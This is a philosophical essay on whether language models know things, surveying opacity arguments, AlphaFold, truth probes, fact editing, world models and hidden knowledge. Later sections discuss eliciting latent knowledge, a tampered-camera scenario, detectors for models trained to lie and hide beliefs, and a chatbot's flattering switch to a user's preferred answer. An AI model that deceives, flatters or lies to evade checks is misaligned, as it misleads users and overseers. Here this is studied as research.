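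Stein and Raidl argue that the training of neural networks is hard to understand for some of the same reasons that complex natural systems are. Training starts from random weights, and small differences in those weights can grow, just as a small change in where a ball is placed on the ridge of a roof can determine which side it rolls down. Training also involves feedback, since each adjustment starts from weights that earlier adjustments produced. Finally, the course of training depends on the data. They conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because networks could not learn as they do without these features.

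Their argument concerns networks that learn from labelled examples, so it may need changes before it applies to the later stages of a chatbot's training. It also supports the claim that training is hard to predict better than the claim that nobody could ever explain it. A geologist may discover what set off an avalanche that she could not have predicted. Similarly, developers can save a model's weights at many points in training and compare them afterwards.

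The kind of opacity that matters depends on the theory of knowledge. If Lyons is right that justification depends on the algorithm behind a belief, prediction opacity hides what we need to know to judge whether a system's belief is justified. Learning opacity also matters if an internal state gets its function from its history, as Dretske held, or if the process that has to be reliable includes the training.

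### Learning from a system and crediting it with knowledge

Discussions of opacity often treat two questions as one: whether people can gain knowledge by using an opaque system, and whether the system itself knows anything. Müller, for example, writes of standard opacity that "the systems know things but we do not". Opacity establishes only that we do not know how a system reached its output, which is no evidence that the system knows anything.

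Whether a system knows something and whether others can reasonably rely on it are questions that can have different answers. People can reasonably rely on a thermometer, though it doesn't know the temperature. Conversely, if simple reliabilism is right, the clairvoyant Norman knows where the President is, but a stranger with good reason to think all clairvoyants are frauds could not reasonably take his word for it.

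The best-known answer to the question about users is computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek (2018) developed for computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust*. It applies Goldman's reliabilism to the people who use a computation. On this view, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, even though they usually cannot follow its steps.

They do need some way to tell that it is reliable. According to Zakharova's *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2024), the indicators that Durán and Formanek propose include verification, validation, robustness and expert knowledge. Suppose engineers simulate floods in a river valley. They verify the program by checking that it solves its equations correctly, and validate it by comparing its results with records of past floods. The results are robust if they stay much the same when the engineers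 vary the model's assumptions. People who know the river can also judge whether the results make sense.

Durán has since extended the account to algorithms in general, but not every indicator carries over easily to a chatbot. A user can validate the chatbot's answers about Japanese gardens against an atlas and test their robustness by rewording the questions. Verification is harder, because an answer such as "Okayama" is not meant to be the solution to an equation.

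Doboszewski and Elder defend a similar view with an example from astronomy. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to make images of black holes, but it samples so little of the signal that many different images would fit the data. The analysis is also slow (an image published in 2024 used observations from 2018), so astronomers are interested in faster machine-learning methods. Doboszewski and Elder argue that such methods can be reliable even if opaque, but that astronomers should trust them only where other methods provide an independent check. Where such a check exists, they see little need to make the methods interpretable. A chatbot's answer about Koraku-en would meet this condition, but its claim about something nobody else has investigated would not.

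### The AlphaFold trilemma

For most of AlphaFold's predictions, nobody has carried out an independent check. By 2020, scientists had collected about 170,000 protein structures, most of them determined by slow and expensive experiments. By 2024, AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million. Scientists still do not know a general principle that explains how a protein's sequence of amino acids determines its shape. Zakharova argues that we therefore have to give up one of three plausible claims:

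1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. A prediction that no experiment has confirmed is scientific knowledge only if it can be derived in an appropriate way from theories, laws or mechanisms that are themselves scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, where something is strongly opaque if no human knows it and no human has any way of accessing it.

Zakharova supports the claim that AlphaFold produces knowledge by pointing out that scientists use structures from its database in drug research without testing each one. She defends the requirement that predictions be derivable with two examples. We know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because a known theory implies it. But if a guru had a good record of predicting Nobel-worthy discoveries, we would not treat the predictions themselves as scientific knowledge. As for strong opacity, if a black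 box fell out of the sky, it would seem absurd to count its inaccessible contents as part of science.

The claims conflict because an unconfirmed structure can be scientific knowledge only if it comes from a principle that is also scientific knowledge. Scientists have no such principle of protein folding, so the only candidate is whatever AlphaFold learned in training. If no human can access what it learned, some scientific knowledge is strongly opaque.

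Zakharova accepts this conclusion and rejects the claim that scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. She draws on Alexander Bird, who argues that what science knows does not reduce to what individual scientists know. On Bird's account, scientific knowledge must be propositional, mechanisms must filter out falsehoods, and the results must be usable in further research or decisions. A reviewed textbook in a library can contain such knowledge even if nobody has its contents in mind. In Zakharova's solution, the knower is therefore science as a collective enterprise, and not any individual scientist, because none of them knows the principle. AlphaFold does not have to be a knower either, because on this account the principle counts as knowledge through its role in science and requires no mental state.

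Zakharova goes further than Bird's example, because people can read a textbook but have no similar access to AlphaFold's principle. She replies that access matters only because it is usually how knowledge plays its social role, and that the principle plays this role by guiding research through AlphaFold's predictions. This seems too generous, because a barometer's mechanism also guides people's decisions about whether to take an umbrella, yet the mechanism is not part of what anyone knows, even collectively.

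Another problem is that AlphaFold may rely on shortcuts that do not reflect how proteins fold, rather than on a principle of protein folding. Zakharova acknowledges this possibility but leaves it for another investigation. Only what is true can be known, so a false principle would not be scientific knowledge. By her own standard, predictions derived from it would not be either, however accurate.

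The requirement that predictions be derivable from known principles seems easier to give up. Zakharova defends it by comparing AlphaFold's success rate with the odds in a lottery. Someone who knows only that one ticket in a million wins does not know that their own ticket will lose. But the odds are the same for every ticket, including the winner, whereas AlphaFold's prediction depends on the particular protein. A thermometer is a better comparison. Fahrenheit's thermometers worked well in the 1720s, long before physicists had a satisfactory theory of heat, and people surely learned the temperature from them.

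Zakharova also considers computational reliabilism inadequate here, because there is neither a theory nor enough data to compare AlphaFold's new structures against. However, researchers can test AlphaFold on proteins whose structures experimenters have determined but not yet published. Success on these is evidence that it is right about similar proteins. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues describe AlphaFold's predictions as valuable hypotheses that do not replace experiments, which suggests that an untested prediction is not yet knowledge.

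Another dispute about AlphaFold concerns trust between scientists, who often rely on work they do not understand because they trust a colleague who does. Inkeri Koskinen has argued that when a network is essentially opaque, there is no such colleague to trust. *Of opaque oracles* presents AlphaFold2 as a counterexample, and denies that dependence on AI in science raises new problems of this kind. If that is right, the scientific community can learn from AlphaFold even if nobody in it fully understands the system, though this does not settle whether AlphaFold itself knows anything about proteins.

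### Interpretability as a condition of knowledge

One of the definitions that Fierro and colleagues applied to Llama-3 seems to make whether a system knows something depend partly on who is studying it, although one would expect this to depend only on the system and the world. They adapt the justified-true-belief analysis by replacing justification with interpretability, so that a model knows that p if and only if p is true, the model believes that p, and the model, or its inference that p, is "partially interpretable". They mention several methods that might provide interpretability, such as tracing an answer to texts in the training data, getting the model to write out its reasoning, or having it cite sources.

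Suppose that in March no method can show what produces a model's answer of "Okayama". In April, a laboratory publishes a method that traces the answer to several accurate descriptions of the garden. The model's weights and answers have not changed. Yet if "interpretable" means that we can now interpret it, this definition implies that the model did not know in March where the garden was, but does know in April. If everyone later forgot the method, the model would stop knowing. If only the laboratory could use the method, the model would count as knowing where the garden is for the laboratory, but not for anyone else.

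We could avoid this result by requiring only that somebody could in principle interpret the model. Publishing an interpretation method would then not change what the model knows. But interpretability would still be a poor substitute for justification, because bad grounds can be easy to interpret. Jones's method of identifying elms by the magic number nine is clear, but it does not justify his belief. A program that always names the first city on an alphabetical list is easier to interpret than any language model, but it has no good grounds for its answers.

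In a footnote, Fierro and colleagues take their condition to mean that the model can provide a rationale for p, possibly by ad hoc methods. That would make the model's knowledge depend less on our tools. However, the rationale Claude gave for its sum of 36 and 59 was the school method, which it had not used. Fierro and colleagues also say that researchers must verify the steps of a model's written reasoning, but checking that the steps are correct does not establish that the answer depended on them.

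The definition is much easier to defend as a standard for evaluating models. Fierro and colleagues want to give researchers practical tests, which they expect may change completely as people learn more about how models work. Similarly, athletics officials recognise a sprint record only if approved equipment measured the time and the wind. Somebody who runs the same time alone in a park is just as fast, but the run doesn't count as a record. Researchers could likewise agree to report that a model knows something only when they can identify a good ground for its answer. Their tools would then limit what they could report, as in any science, without affecting what the model knows.

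Such a rule would stop researchers from treating every correct answer as knowledge. It may be too strict where a model has an excellent record on similar questions, since computational reliabilists would already trust its answers. But even a chatbot with a good record might have guessed the answer "Okayama" rather than retrieved it, and researchers would have to look at what happened inside the model to find out.

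## What has been found inside language models

A language model's developers can record every activation, or internal number, that leads to an answer such as "Okayama". For about a decade, researchers have tried to work out what these numbers represent and which of them affect the model's answers. Most of their results concern whether models have states like beliefs. A few concern what a model bases its answers on, which matters for justification.

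### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model processes true sentences about gardens differently from false ones. She labels sentences as true or false herself, gives them to the model, and records its activations at the end of each one, because information in these models flows forward and only the last tokens can draw on the whole sentence. Each layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations for the last token, while the invented model in this table has two.

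| Sentence | Label | First number | Second number | Second minus first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenroku-en is in Kanazawa | true | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Koishikawa Korakuen is in Tokyo | true | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Kenroku-en is in Nagoya | false | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Koishikawa Korakuen is in Osaka | false | 4 | 0 | −4 |

The difference between the two activations separates the true sentences from the false ones, though neither activation does so alone. A probe is a simple program that finds a rule like this from labelled examples and applies it to new sentences. If the activations for "Koraku-en is in Okayama" are 1 and 3, the difference is 2. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e⁻²), turns this into a probability of 0.88 that the sentence is true. Researchers call a weighted combination of activations a direction, and they call it a truth direction if it separates true sentences from false ones.

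If a probe does well on new sentences, the model's activations carry information about which sentences are true, but the model may not use that information. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by predicting the opposite of what her uncle says, because he is always wrong. Her forecasts are accurate, but he does not believe them or act on them.

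A probe might also compute some of the information it appears to find in a network. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a probe that recovers the list of moves in a board game from a network's activations, then works out the position using rules it learned in its own training. The network might not represent the position. Researchers usually keep probes simple, which makes this less likely.

### The search for a truth direction

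In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements about cities, companies, animals and other subjects. The probes also did well on subjects they had not been trained on, which suggested that they were detecting a general marker of truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, an early model from Meta. A probe that read the model's last layer classified 82.6% of statements about science correctly. But on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy was only 40.8%, which is worse than chance. Training the probe on negated statements about companies as well as the plain statements about science raised this only to 52.6%.

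The probes had apparently learned to detect something that correlates with truth in plain sentences. It might have been whether a sentence is both true and free of negation, or both true and commonly believed. Researchers can rule out the first possibility by choosing different sentences. The second is harder to rule out, because they can only label sentences whose truth they are sure of, and most of those are commonly believed.

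Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and gives the model two versions of it, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". The probe assigns each version a probability of being true. Call these p(yes) and p(no). Training adjusts the probe to make the following penalty as small as possible across many questions:

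[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first part makes the probe consistent, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second makes it favor one version over the other. A probe that gives 0.9 to both versions has a penalty of 1.45, and one that gives 0.5 to both has a penalty of 0.25. If it gives 0.95 to one and 0.05 to the other, the penalty is 0.0025. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is right. Burns and colleagues hoped that few things in a model besides truth would behave so consistently.

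They tried the method on ten sets of questions. Averaged over five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one option. They also put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. If the probe was reading UnifiedQA's beliefs, the model still believed the right answers when it gave wrong ones.

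Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the penalty cannot single out truth. A probe can reach zero penalty using any feature that divides questions into two groups, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. If it outputs yes for every question in one group and no for every question in the other, it is perfectly consistent and confident.

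The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They gave Chinchilla, a model from Google DeepMind, film reviews with either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end. Three unsupervised methods, including contrast-consistent search, did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and often sorted them by the added word. In another experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion. That prompt also said that Alice was an expert and that everyone copied her answers, so representing her opinion prominently would help a model predict how the text continued.

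Farquhar and colleagues expect future unsupervised methods to have similar difficulty distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it simulates knows. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) offers a partial fix, grouping similar activations and removing the differences between groups before training the probe. This helps with distractions like "Banana", but not with telling whether an opinion is Alice's or the model's.

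These failures undermine the inference from "a probe can read this" to "the model believes this". They do not show that models have no beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann say this too, and regard whether models have beliefs as a largely empirical question.

### Truth directions since 2025

More recent work has largely answered the objection about negation. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on every layer of four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes on some early layers classified sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" almost perfectly but misclassified nearly every negated sentence. Probes on the middle layers classified both kinds accurately. The model seems to represent whether a sentence contains a negation in earlier layers than it represents whether the sentence is true.

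This doesn't quite explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they probed the last few layers of LLaMA 30b, not the early ones. The model may have been the problem. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success with negation depends more on the model than on the type of probe, and *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that negating sentences made no difference to its probes.

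Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions are reliable mainly when a model only has to recall facts, and less reliable when it has to compute something, as with "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* tested whether probes do worse when the wording of a sentence is less predictable to the model. For Gemma-3-12B, probes did worse on two sets of questions but showed no clear trend on two others. A probe might therefore mark "Koraku-en is in Okayama" as true but fail on an unusual paraphrase. These findings count against uniformity, one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions for belief.

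Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that models have both general and specialised truth directions. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth, including definitions, logic and facts about fictional worlds. Probes trained on one kind mostly worked on the others, except for flattery. To test flattery, the researchers recorded the model's answers to science questions, then asked again as a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. When the model switched to the user's answer, probes trained on the other kinds of truth could hardly detect it, scoring about 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so a general direction does exist.

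When Ying and colleagues then changed the model's activations along a specialised direction, the model became more confident in right answers relative to wrong ones. Changes along the general direction made it slightly worse. The general direction may therefore be like the forecasts drawn from the uncle's advice, which are accurate but play no part in his decisions, in which case it is not a state of believing.

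What a model represents as true can also change during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information represented as factual at the start can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. Information about the subject under discussion changes in this way much more than unrelated facts do. The change occurs even when researchers replay a script that another model wrote. The model's own beliefs may have changed, or it may have taken on the outlook of a character in the script. In the second case, the probe is measuring the character's beliefs, as it did with Alice's. Either way, a probe that marks Koraku-en's location correctly before a conversation may not show what the chatbot represents when a user asks about it twenty messages later.

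### Testing whether a model uses a signal

Researchers test whether a model uses a signal by changing that signal. Goldstein and Levinstein give an example from grammar. After "I ate these", a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". Researchers might find activations that seem to mark "these" as plural. If switching the marking to singular makes "apple" more likely, the model was relying on those activations.

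Millière and Buckner describe using the same method to explain mistakes. Suppose a model gives a singular subject a plural verb, and a probe shows that the model has marked the subject as plural. If changing the mark to singular also corrects the verb, that is good evidence that the model made the mistake because it misrepresented the subject. A similar test could help explain why a software agent says Koraku-en is in Okayama but books a train to Kyoto. If changing a single representation of the garden's location altered both the answer and the booking, the agent probably had one belief about the garden and made a slip.

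### Editing stored facts

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues used interventions to look for individual facts in GPT-family models. Their method, causal tracing, has three stages. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) calls them the clean, corrupted and restoration runs. In the clean run, the model completes a sentence correctly, for example by placing the Space Needle in Seattle. In the corrupted run, the researchers add noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and the model loses the answer. In the restoration runs, they repeat the corrupted run many times, each time restoring a few of the original activations, to see which ones bring "Seattle" back. Restoring activations in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, had a particularly strong effect.

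Meng and colleagues then altered the weights of one middle layer to change particular facts in the model. The experiment that Budding cites as evidence of shared internal causes used this method to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The result is relevant to the belief condition but is not evidence of justification. The edited model places the tower in Rome because engineers changed its weights, and it would do the same if the tower really were there.

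In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found almost no connection between how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer and how well editing that layer worked. They could often change a fact by editing layers where tracing had found little sign of it. A successful edit therefore does not show where the fact is stored. This weakened the natural conclusion that tracing had found the fact's location and that editing worked because it changed the weights there.

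Wang and colleagues describe another view, in which a model's knowledge lies in the connections between its parts. On one account of how a model completes "The capital of Ireland is", some layers first gather information about Ireland, information about the relation "capital of" then moves to the last token, and later layers extract "Dublin". If that is right, there may be no single place where the model stores the fact, and a successful edit is weak evidence about how the model produced its answer before the edit. Representationalists could still say that the model believes the fact, because they require an internal state with the right role, and that state could be spread over many layers.

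### The route from Dallas to Austin

Anthropic's 2025 research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 also examined how the model answers a question that takes two steps. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The researchers found that it identified the state first instead of recalling the whole answer from memory. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for the idea of a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

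This experiment bears on justification more directly than truth probes do. A person who believes that Austin is the capital because she knows that Dallas is in Texas has better grounds for her belief than someone who has only heard "Dallas" and "Austin" together. The replacement shows that something in the model that stands for Texas contributed to the answer, as it would if the model had reasoned from one fact to the other. On Lyons's version of reliabilism, justification depends on this kind of fact about a procedure.

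This evidence is incomplete. The researchers also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the answer did not depend only on the step through Texas. Their method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short questions. A feature for Texas is also not yet a belief that Dallas is in Texas, just as the word "Texas" is not a sentence. Finally, the experiment used a question that a model can answer in steps. Answering "Where is Koraku-en?" may involve no middle step to replace, in which case the model would need some other kind of ground for its answer.

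In very simple networks, researchers can sometimes identify the whole procedure. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network trained to add numbers that wrap round like hours on a clock, so that nine plus five makes two. The network first memorised the examples, then later in training switched to a general method that places the numbers on a circle and adds them as angles. Both methods give the same answers to familiar sums, so those answers could not show which one the network was using, but the second method also works on sums the network has never seen. A reliabilist could therefore say that the network's answers became justified during training. Nobody has produced a comparable account of how a large chatbot recalls where things are.

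### Maps and game boards

Evidence about world models bears on whether a model has what Yildirim and Paul call worldly knowledge. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without including the rules or a description of the board. Using probes, they could read from the network's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they changed the activations so that a square switched colour, the network's suggested moves changed to fit the new position, even when no legal game could have led to it. The network was therefore using something like a map of the board.

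Later studies suggest that the map is less orderly than it seemed. Millière and Buckner cite research that describes the network as having a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of separate and sometimes conflicting rules that together usually give the right result. There is also no evidence that it plays out future moves to plan ahead. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues found a similar problem in a network they trained on Manhattan taxi journeys. It nearly always gave valid directions, but the street map that best fitted those directions included streets that do not exist, and the network did much worse when it had to take detours.

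Some evidence suggests that general-purpose language models also contain maps. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Llama-2 models, and the results formed a recognisable map of the world. They also found individual units in the network that tracked location or time. This weakens Sarah Fisher's point that language models seem to lack a cognitive map. But reading coordinates from a model's activations does not show that the model uses them, and Millière and Buckner say it is still controversial whether full-sized language models use such structures. A chatbot could have a good map of Japan in its activations and still answer "Okayama" because the word often appears near "Koraku-en".

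If the best maps inside language models turn out to be patchy, the models might still know facts about places, just as a person can know Burkina Faso's capital without being able to find it on a map. The patchiness matters more for reliability, since a model that relies on a collection of local rules may do well on ordinary questions and fail on slightly unusual ones.

### Facts that models encode but do not state

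Developers often test a model's knowledge by looking at its answers. Wang and colleagues, for example, say that a model has mastered a piece of knowledge if it can correctly fill in a blank in a sentence about it. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Zorik Gekhman and colleagues asked whether models encode facts that such a test would miss.

"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" defines a model's knowledge of a question as the proportion of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer receives the higher score. This proportion measures external knowledge when the scores come from the probabilities the model gives to its words, and internal knowledge when they come from a probe on the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge when its internal figure is higher than its external one.

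Suppose "Okayama" is the only correct answer and a model has also produced four wrong ones. The model's external knowledge is 0.5 if its probabilities rank "Okayama" above two of the wrong answers, and its internal knowledge is 1 if the probe ranks "Okayama" above all four.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models on factual questions without giving them any documents, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. In every model, they measured more knowledge when they used a probe on the internal states than when they used the outputs. The average relative gap was 40%, for example a score of 0.7 compared with 0.5. In some cases the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

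The result is a little like having a name on the tip of one's tongue. A visitor who cannot recall a garden's name may recognise it when a guide says it. We would normally say that she knew the name all along, because she is the one who recognises it. In Gekhman's experiment, a probe trained on labelled answers to other questions identifies the right answer. The model itself did not use the information, at least not enough to answer correctly. If belief requires a state to guide what the model does, hidden knowledge may fall short of belief, and so of knowledge.

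Their definition also does not require justification, so a model that ranked all the right answers first because of some shallow pattern would still count as knowing them. The experiment is better evidence that a wrong answer does not always mean that a model lacks the relevant information. For example, a chatbot that says "Kyoto" may contain information that favours "Okayama". All three models were fairly small, and the gap may differ in size in the systems people use in late 2026.

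### Eliciting latent knowledge

Some AI safety researchers want to be able to extract any information that a future system has and its users lack, even when the system's ordinary answers are misleading. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021.

The 2021 report "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief might steal the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture still looks normal. The system may have information that the diamond is gone, because it needed this to predict the camera's behaviour, but people who saw only the predicted picture would think the diamond was still there.

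People could try to solve this by training a second program, a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using the system's activations, but they can train it only on cases where they can check the answer. On those cases, a reporter that gives the answer implied by the system's information would do as well as one that gives the answer a person watching the camera would reach. Their answers would differ only when the camera footage misleads people, and then nobody can tell which reporter the training produced.

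Levinstein and Herrmann raised the same difficulty about "true" and "true and commonly believed". It hardly matters for Koraku-en, because we can look at an atlas. But when a system has discovered something that nobody else has, saying that it "knows" this is of little use to people who cannot tell which of its outputs express what it knows.

Burns and colleagues presented their method as a first step towards a solution, and Farquhar and colleagues' results show why it was not enough. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors under conditions closer to the problem. Researchers must know what a model believes before they can say that it is lying, so Cooney trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and checked for these beliefs in the models' written reasoning and behaviour on other tasks.

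When prompts told 31 ordinary models of very different sizes to lie, all four detectors did better on the more capable models. On the 13 specially trained models, the three detectors that relied on activations or word probabilities did much worse. The fourth, which judged the written reasoning, remained strong, with an accuracy of 82% averaged over lies and honest answers. That figure is partly an artefact, because Cooney selected models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

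A simpler approach is to ask a model whether its earlier statements were truthful. Anthropic tried this on models that researchers had trained to lie, and the answers scored 0.82 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Further training in honesty raised the best result only to 0.88. This is useful for catching lies, but it depends on the model's cooperation, and a model that lied consistently enough would also lie about having lied. It also tests only whether a model says what it believes, and an honest model may still be mistaken about, for example, which city Koraku-en is in.

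### Reading attitudes and not only concepts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that researchers should try to identify a system's propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be so. His proposed goal is "thought logging", which means keeping a running record of the attitudes that matter to what a system is doing. An entry might record that a chatbot is nearly certain that Koraku-en is in Okayama and aims to plan a visitor's trip. Millière and Buckner explain that Chalmers means "generalized" attitudes, which play roles like those of belief and desire but need not share every feature of the human versions. A researcher could therefore record them without first settling whether the chatbot has a mind.

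Chalmers argues that existing methods each supply only part of such a log. Researchers can use a probe to test whether a model represents a particular sentence as true, but only if they thought to look for it. Sparse autoencoders can find features that nobody was looking for, but these usually correspond to concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than whole propositions. The same concepts occur in "Kenroku-en is larger than Koraku-en" and "Koraku-en is larger than Kenroku-en", so a list of active features may not be enough to determine which one the model accepts. Written reasoning consists of whole propositions, but a model's written steps can differ from the ones that produced its answer.

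Even a method that could read whole propositions would still have to identify the model's attitude toward each one. A model that writes a novel in which Koraku-en is in Kyoto must represent the garden as being there for the purposes of the story, without believing it. A chatbot asked for directions may also have to represent the user's wish for the garden to be nearby. Researchers would need to examine how the model uses each representation to distinguish these cases from belief, which is harder than finding it.

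A complete log would also be endless. Anyone who believes that Koraku-en is in Okayama presumably also believes that it is not in Paris, on the Moon, and so on. A useful log would have to focus on the attitudes that affect what the system is currently doing, and someone would have to decide which those are.

Activation oracles, a newer technique that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, may help with some of this. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Unlike a probe, it can answer questions it was not trained on. Adam Karvonen and colleagues reported in 2026 that oracles could uncover changes that further training had made to a model. But if an oracle reports that another model represents Koraku-en as being in Okayama, it may be drawing on what it learned about the garden in its own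 training. One could check this by editing the other model to place the garden in Hiroshima and seeing whether the oracle's report changed.

If all this worked, an accurate log might show a firm and true belief that Koraku-en is in Okayama. But a belief that came from a lucky guess about cities with well-known castles would produce the same entry. To distinguish knowledge from a guess, the log would also have to record what led to the belief. For answers that come from the model's weights, that may include texts used in training months earlier.

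## Whether opacity is a reason to withhold the word "knows"

Nobody can yet keep such a log for a large chatbot, and some people conclude that we should not say it knows where Koraku-en is. Their argument is short:

1. We may say that something knows that p only if we can see the internal states that would make this true.
2. We cannot see those states in a language model.
3. So we may not say that a language model knows anything.

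Someone who accepts this argument should be as reluctant to say that the chatbot does not know where the garden is as to say that it does, because both claims depend on the same hidden states. The second premise is slightly exaggerated, because researchers have found some of the internal states behind particular answers, such as the features for Texas that helped Claude get from "Dallas" to the answer "Austin". Defenders can restrict the argument to answers that nobody has traced, which are the great majority.

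### How we judge other people

The usual reply is that the first premise would also stop us from saying that people know things. A visitor who asks a guide the way to Koraku-en has not examined the guide's brain, and a neuroscientist who did could not find the guide's belief about the garden there. Aristotle thought the brain cooled the blood, but he could presumably still tell which of his students knew some geometry. If we may credit people with knowledge based on what they say and do, it seems unfair to demand more of machines.

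The philosopher Zerilli defends a similar view of automated decisions in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*. He argues that we often need only an explanation in terms of something like beliefs and goals to judge whether such a decision is justified, as long as the explanation fits the system's behaviour. He allows that some cases call for a deeper explanation.

The reply refutes the first premise, but a chatbot's answer is still not as good a sign of knowledge as the guide's. We know a lot about the guide before she says anything. Her brain is like ours, and she grew up among people who corrected her mistakes. We have also met thousands of people who could name the city a place was in, and nearly all of them could use that information in other ways, such as to buy the right train ticket.

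We can often see where people get their information, too. Jennifer Nagel, a philosopher who studies how people attribute knowledge, points out that we are very sensitive to where others are looking. According to 3:16 AM's *Why Jennifer Nagel's Knowledge Is Relevant For Educational Thinking*, infants start tracking who has seen what at about the age of one. If the guide is facing the garden's open gate, we don't have to ask whether she knows it is open.

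A user has no such clue when a chatbot answers from its weights. The nearest equivalent is a document in the conversation. If the user has pasted the ministry's text about the garden, she knows the chatbot has access to it, much as she knows what the guide is looking at.

These differences mean that we need more evidence from a chatbot than from a guide, but that evidence need not come from inside the chatbot, because careful tests can make up for a lack of shared background. Biologists say that a jay knows where it hid its food, although its brain is organised quite differently from ours and it doesn't share our upbringing. They base this on experiments in which they moved the food, changed the delay or let another bird watch.

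How much weight to give behaviour is still a matter of judgement. *Interrogating artificial agency* describes the same difficulty in deciding whether artificial systems are agents. People who go by behaviour tend to attribute agency too readily, describing even moving triangles on a screen as agents, while those who go by internal structure tend to dismiss anything not built like familiar minds.

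Opacity may make people too ready to say that a system knows things. De Santis and Rizzi (2025), in *Noosemia*, suggest that users attribute minds to chatbots partly because they cannot work out how the chatbots produce their answers. They compare such users to the audience at a magic show, who know there is a trick but are amazed anyway. De Santis and Rizzi rely largely on their own experiences and have not tested the idea. If they are right, a user's strong impression that a chatbot knows what it is talking about is poor evidence that it does.

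### Signs without their usual causes

Black and yellow stripes are usually a sign that an insect can sting. Hoverflies have the stripes but cannot sting. They evolved the stripes because birds mistook their ancestors for wasps and left them alone.

A language model could write as if it knows something when it does not. People who know a garden well tend to write about it fluently, in detail and without hesitation. Developers train a model to predict such writing, so it learns to write the same way whether or not it has the knowledge that led people to do so. Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober compare machines to animal mimics to argue for caution about attributing consciousness to them, and the same caution seems appropriate for knowledge.

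Children also learn to say that Koraku-en is in Okayama by repeating what adults say, but we have good reason to think they usually come to understand such sentences. Whether language models do too is part of what people disagree about.

Some signs of knowledge are harder to copy than others. A hoverfly can look like a wasp, but it can't sting. Similarly, a model can easily pick up an expert's tone, or phrases such as "as far as I remember", without having any information about the subject. It is harder for it to write a working program that nobody has written before, or to plan a day trip to Koraku-en garden around a train time the user has just mentioned. The answer "Okayama" is easy to copy because it appears next to the garden's name in many texts.

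Imitation also doesn't rule out knowledge, because one good way to predict what knowledgeable people will write is to acquire some of the information they have. Since models learn by imitation, the familiar signs of knowledge are weaker evidence of it in a model than in a person, but they are not evidence against it.

### Block's machine

Ned Block described an extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Suppose that programmers list every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour and store the list in a machine. Each time a user types a message, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything said so far and prints the next reply. For that hour it would converse as well as an intelligent person, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

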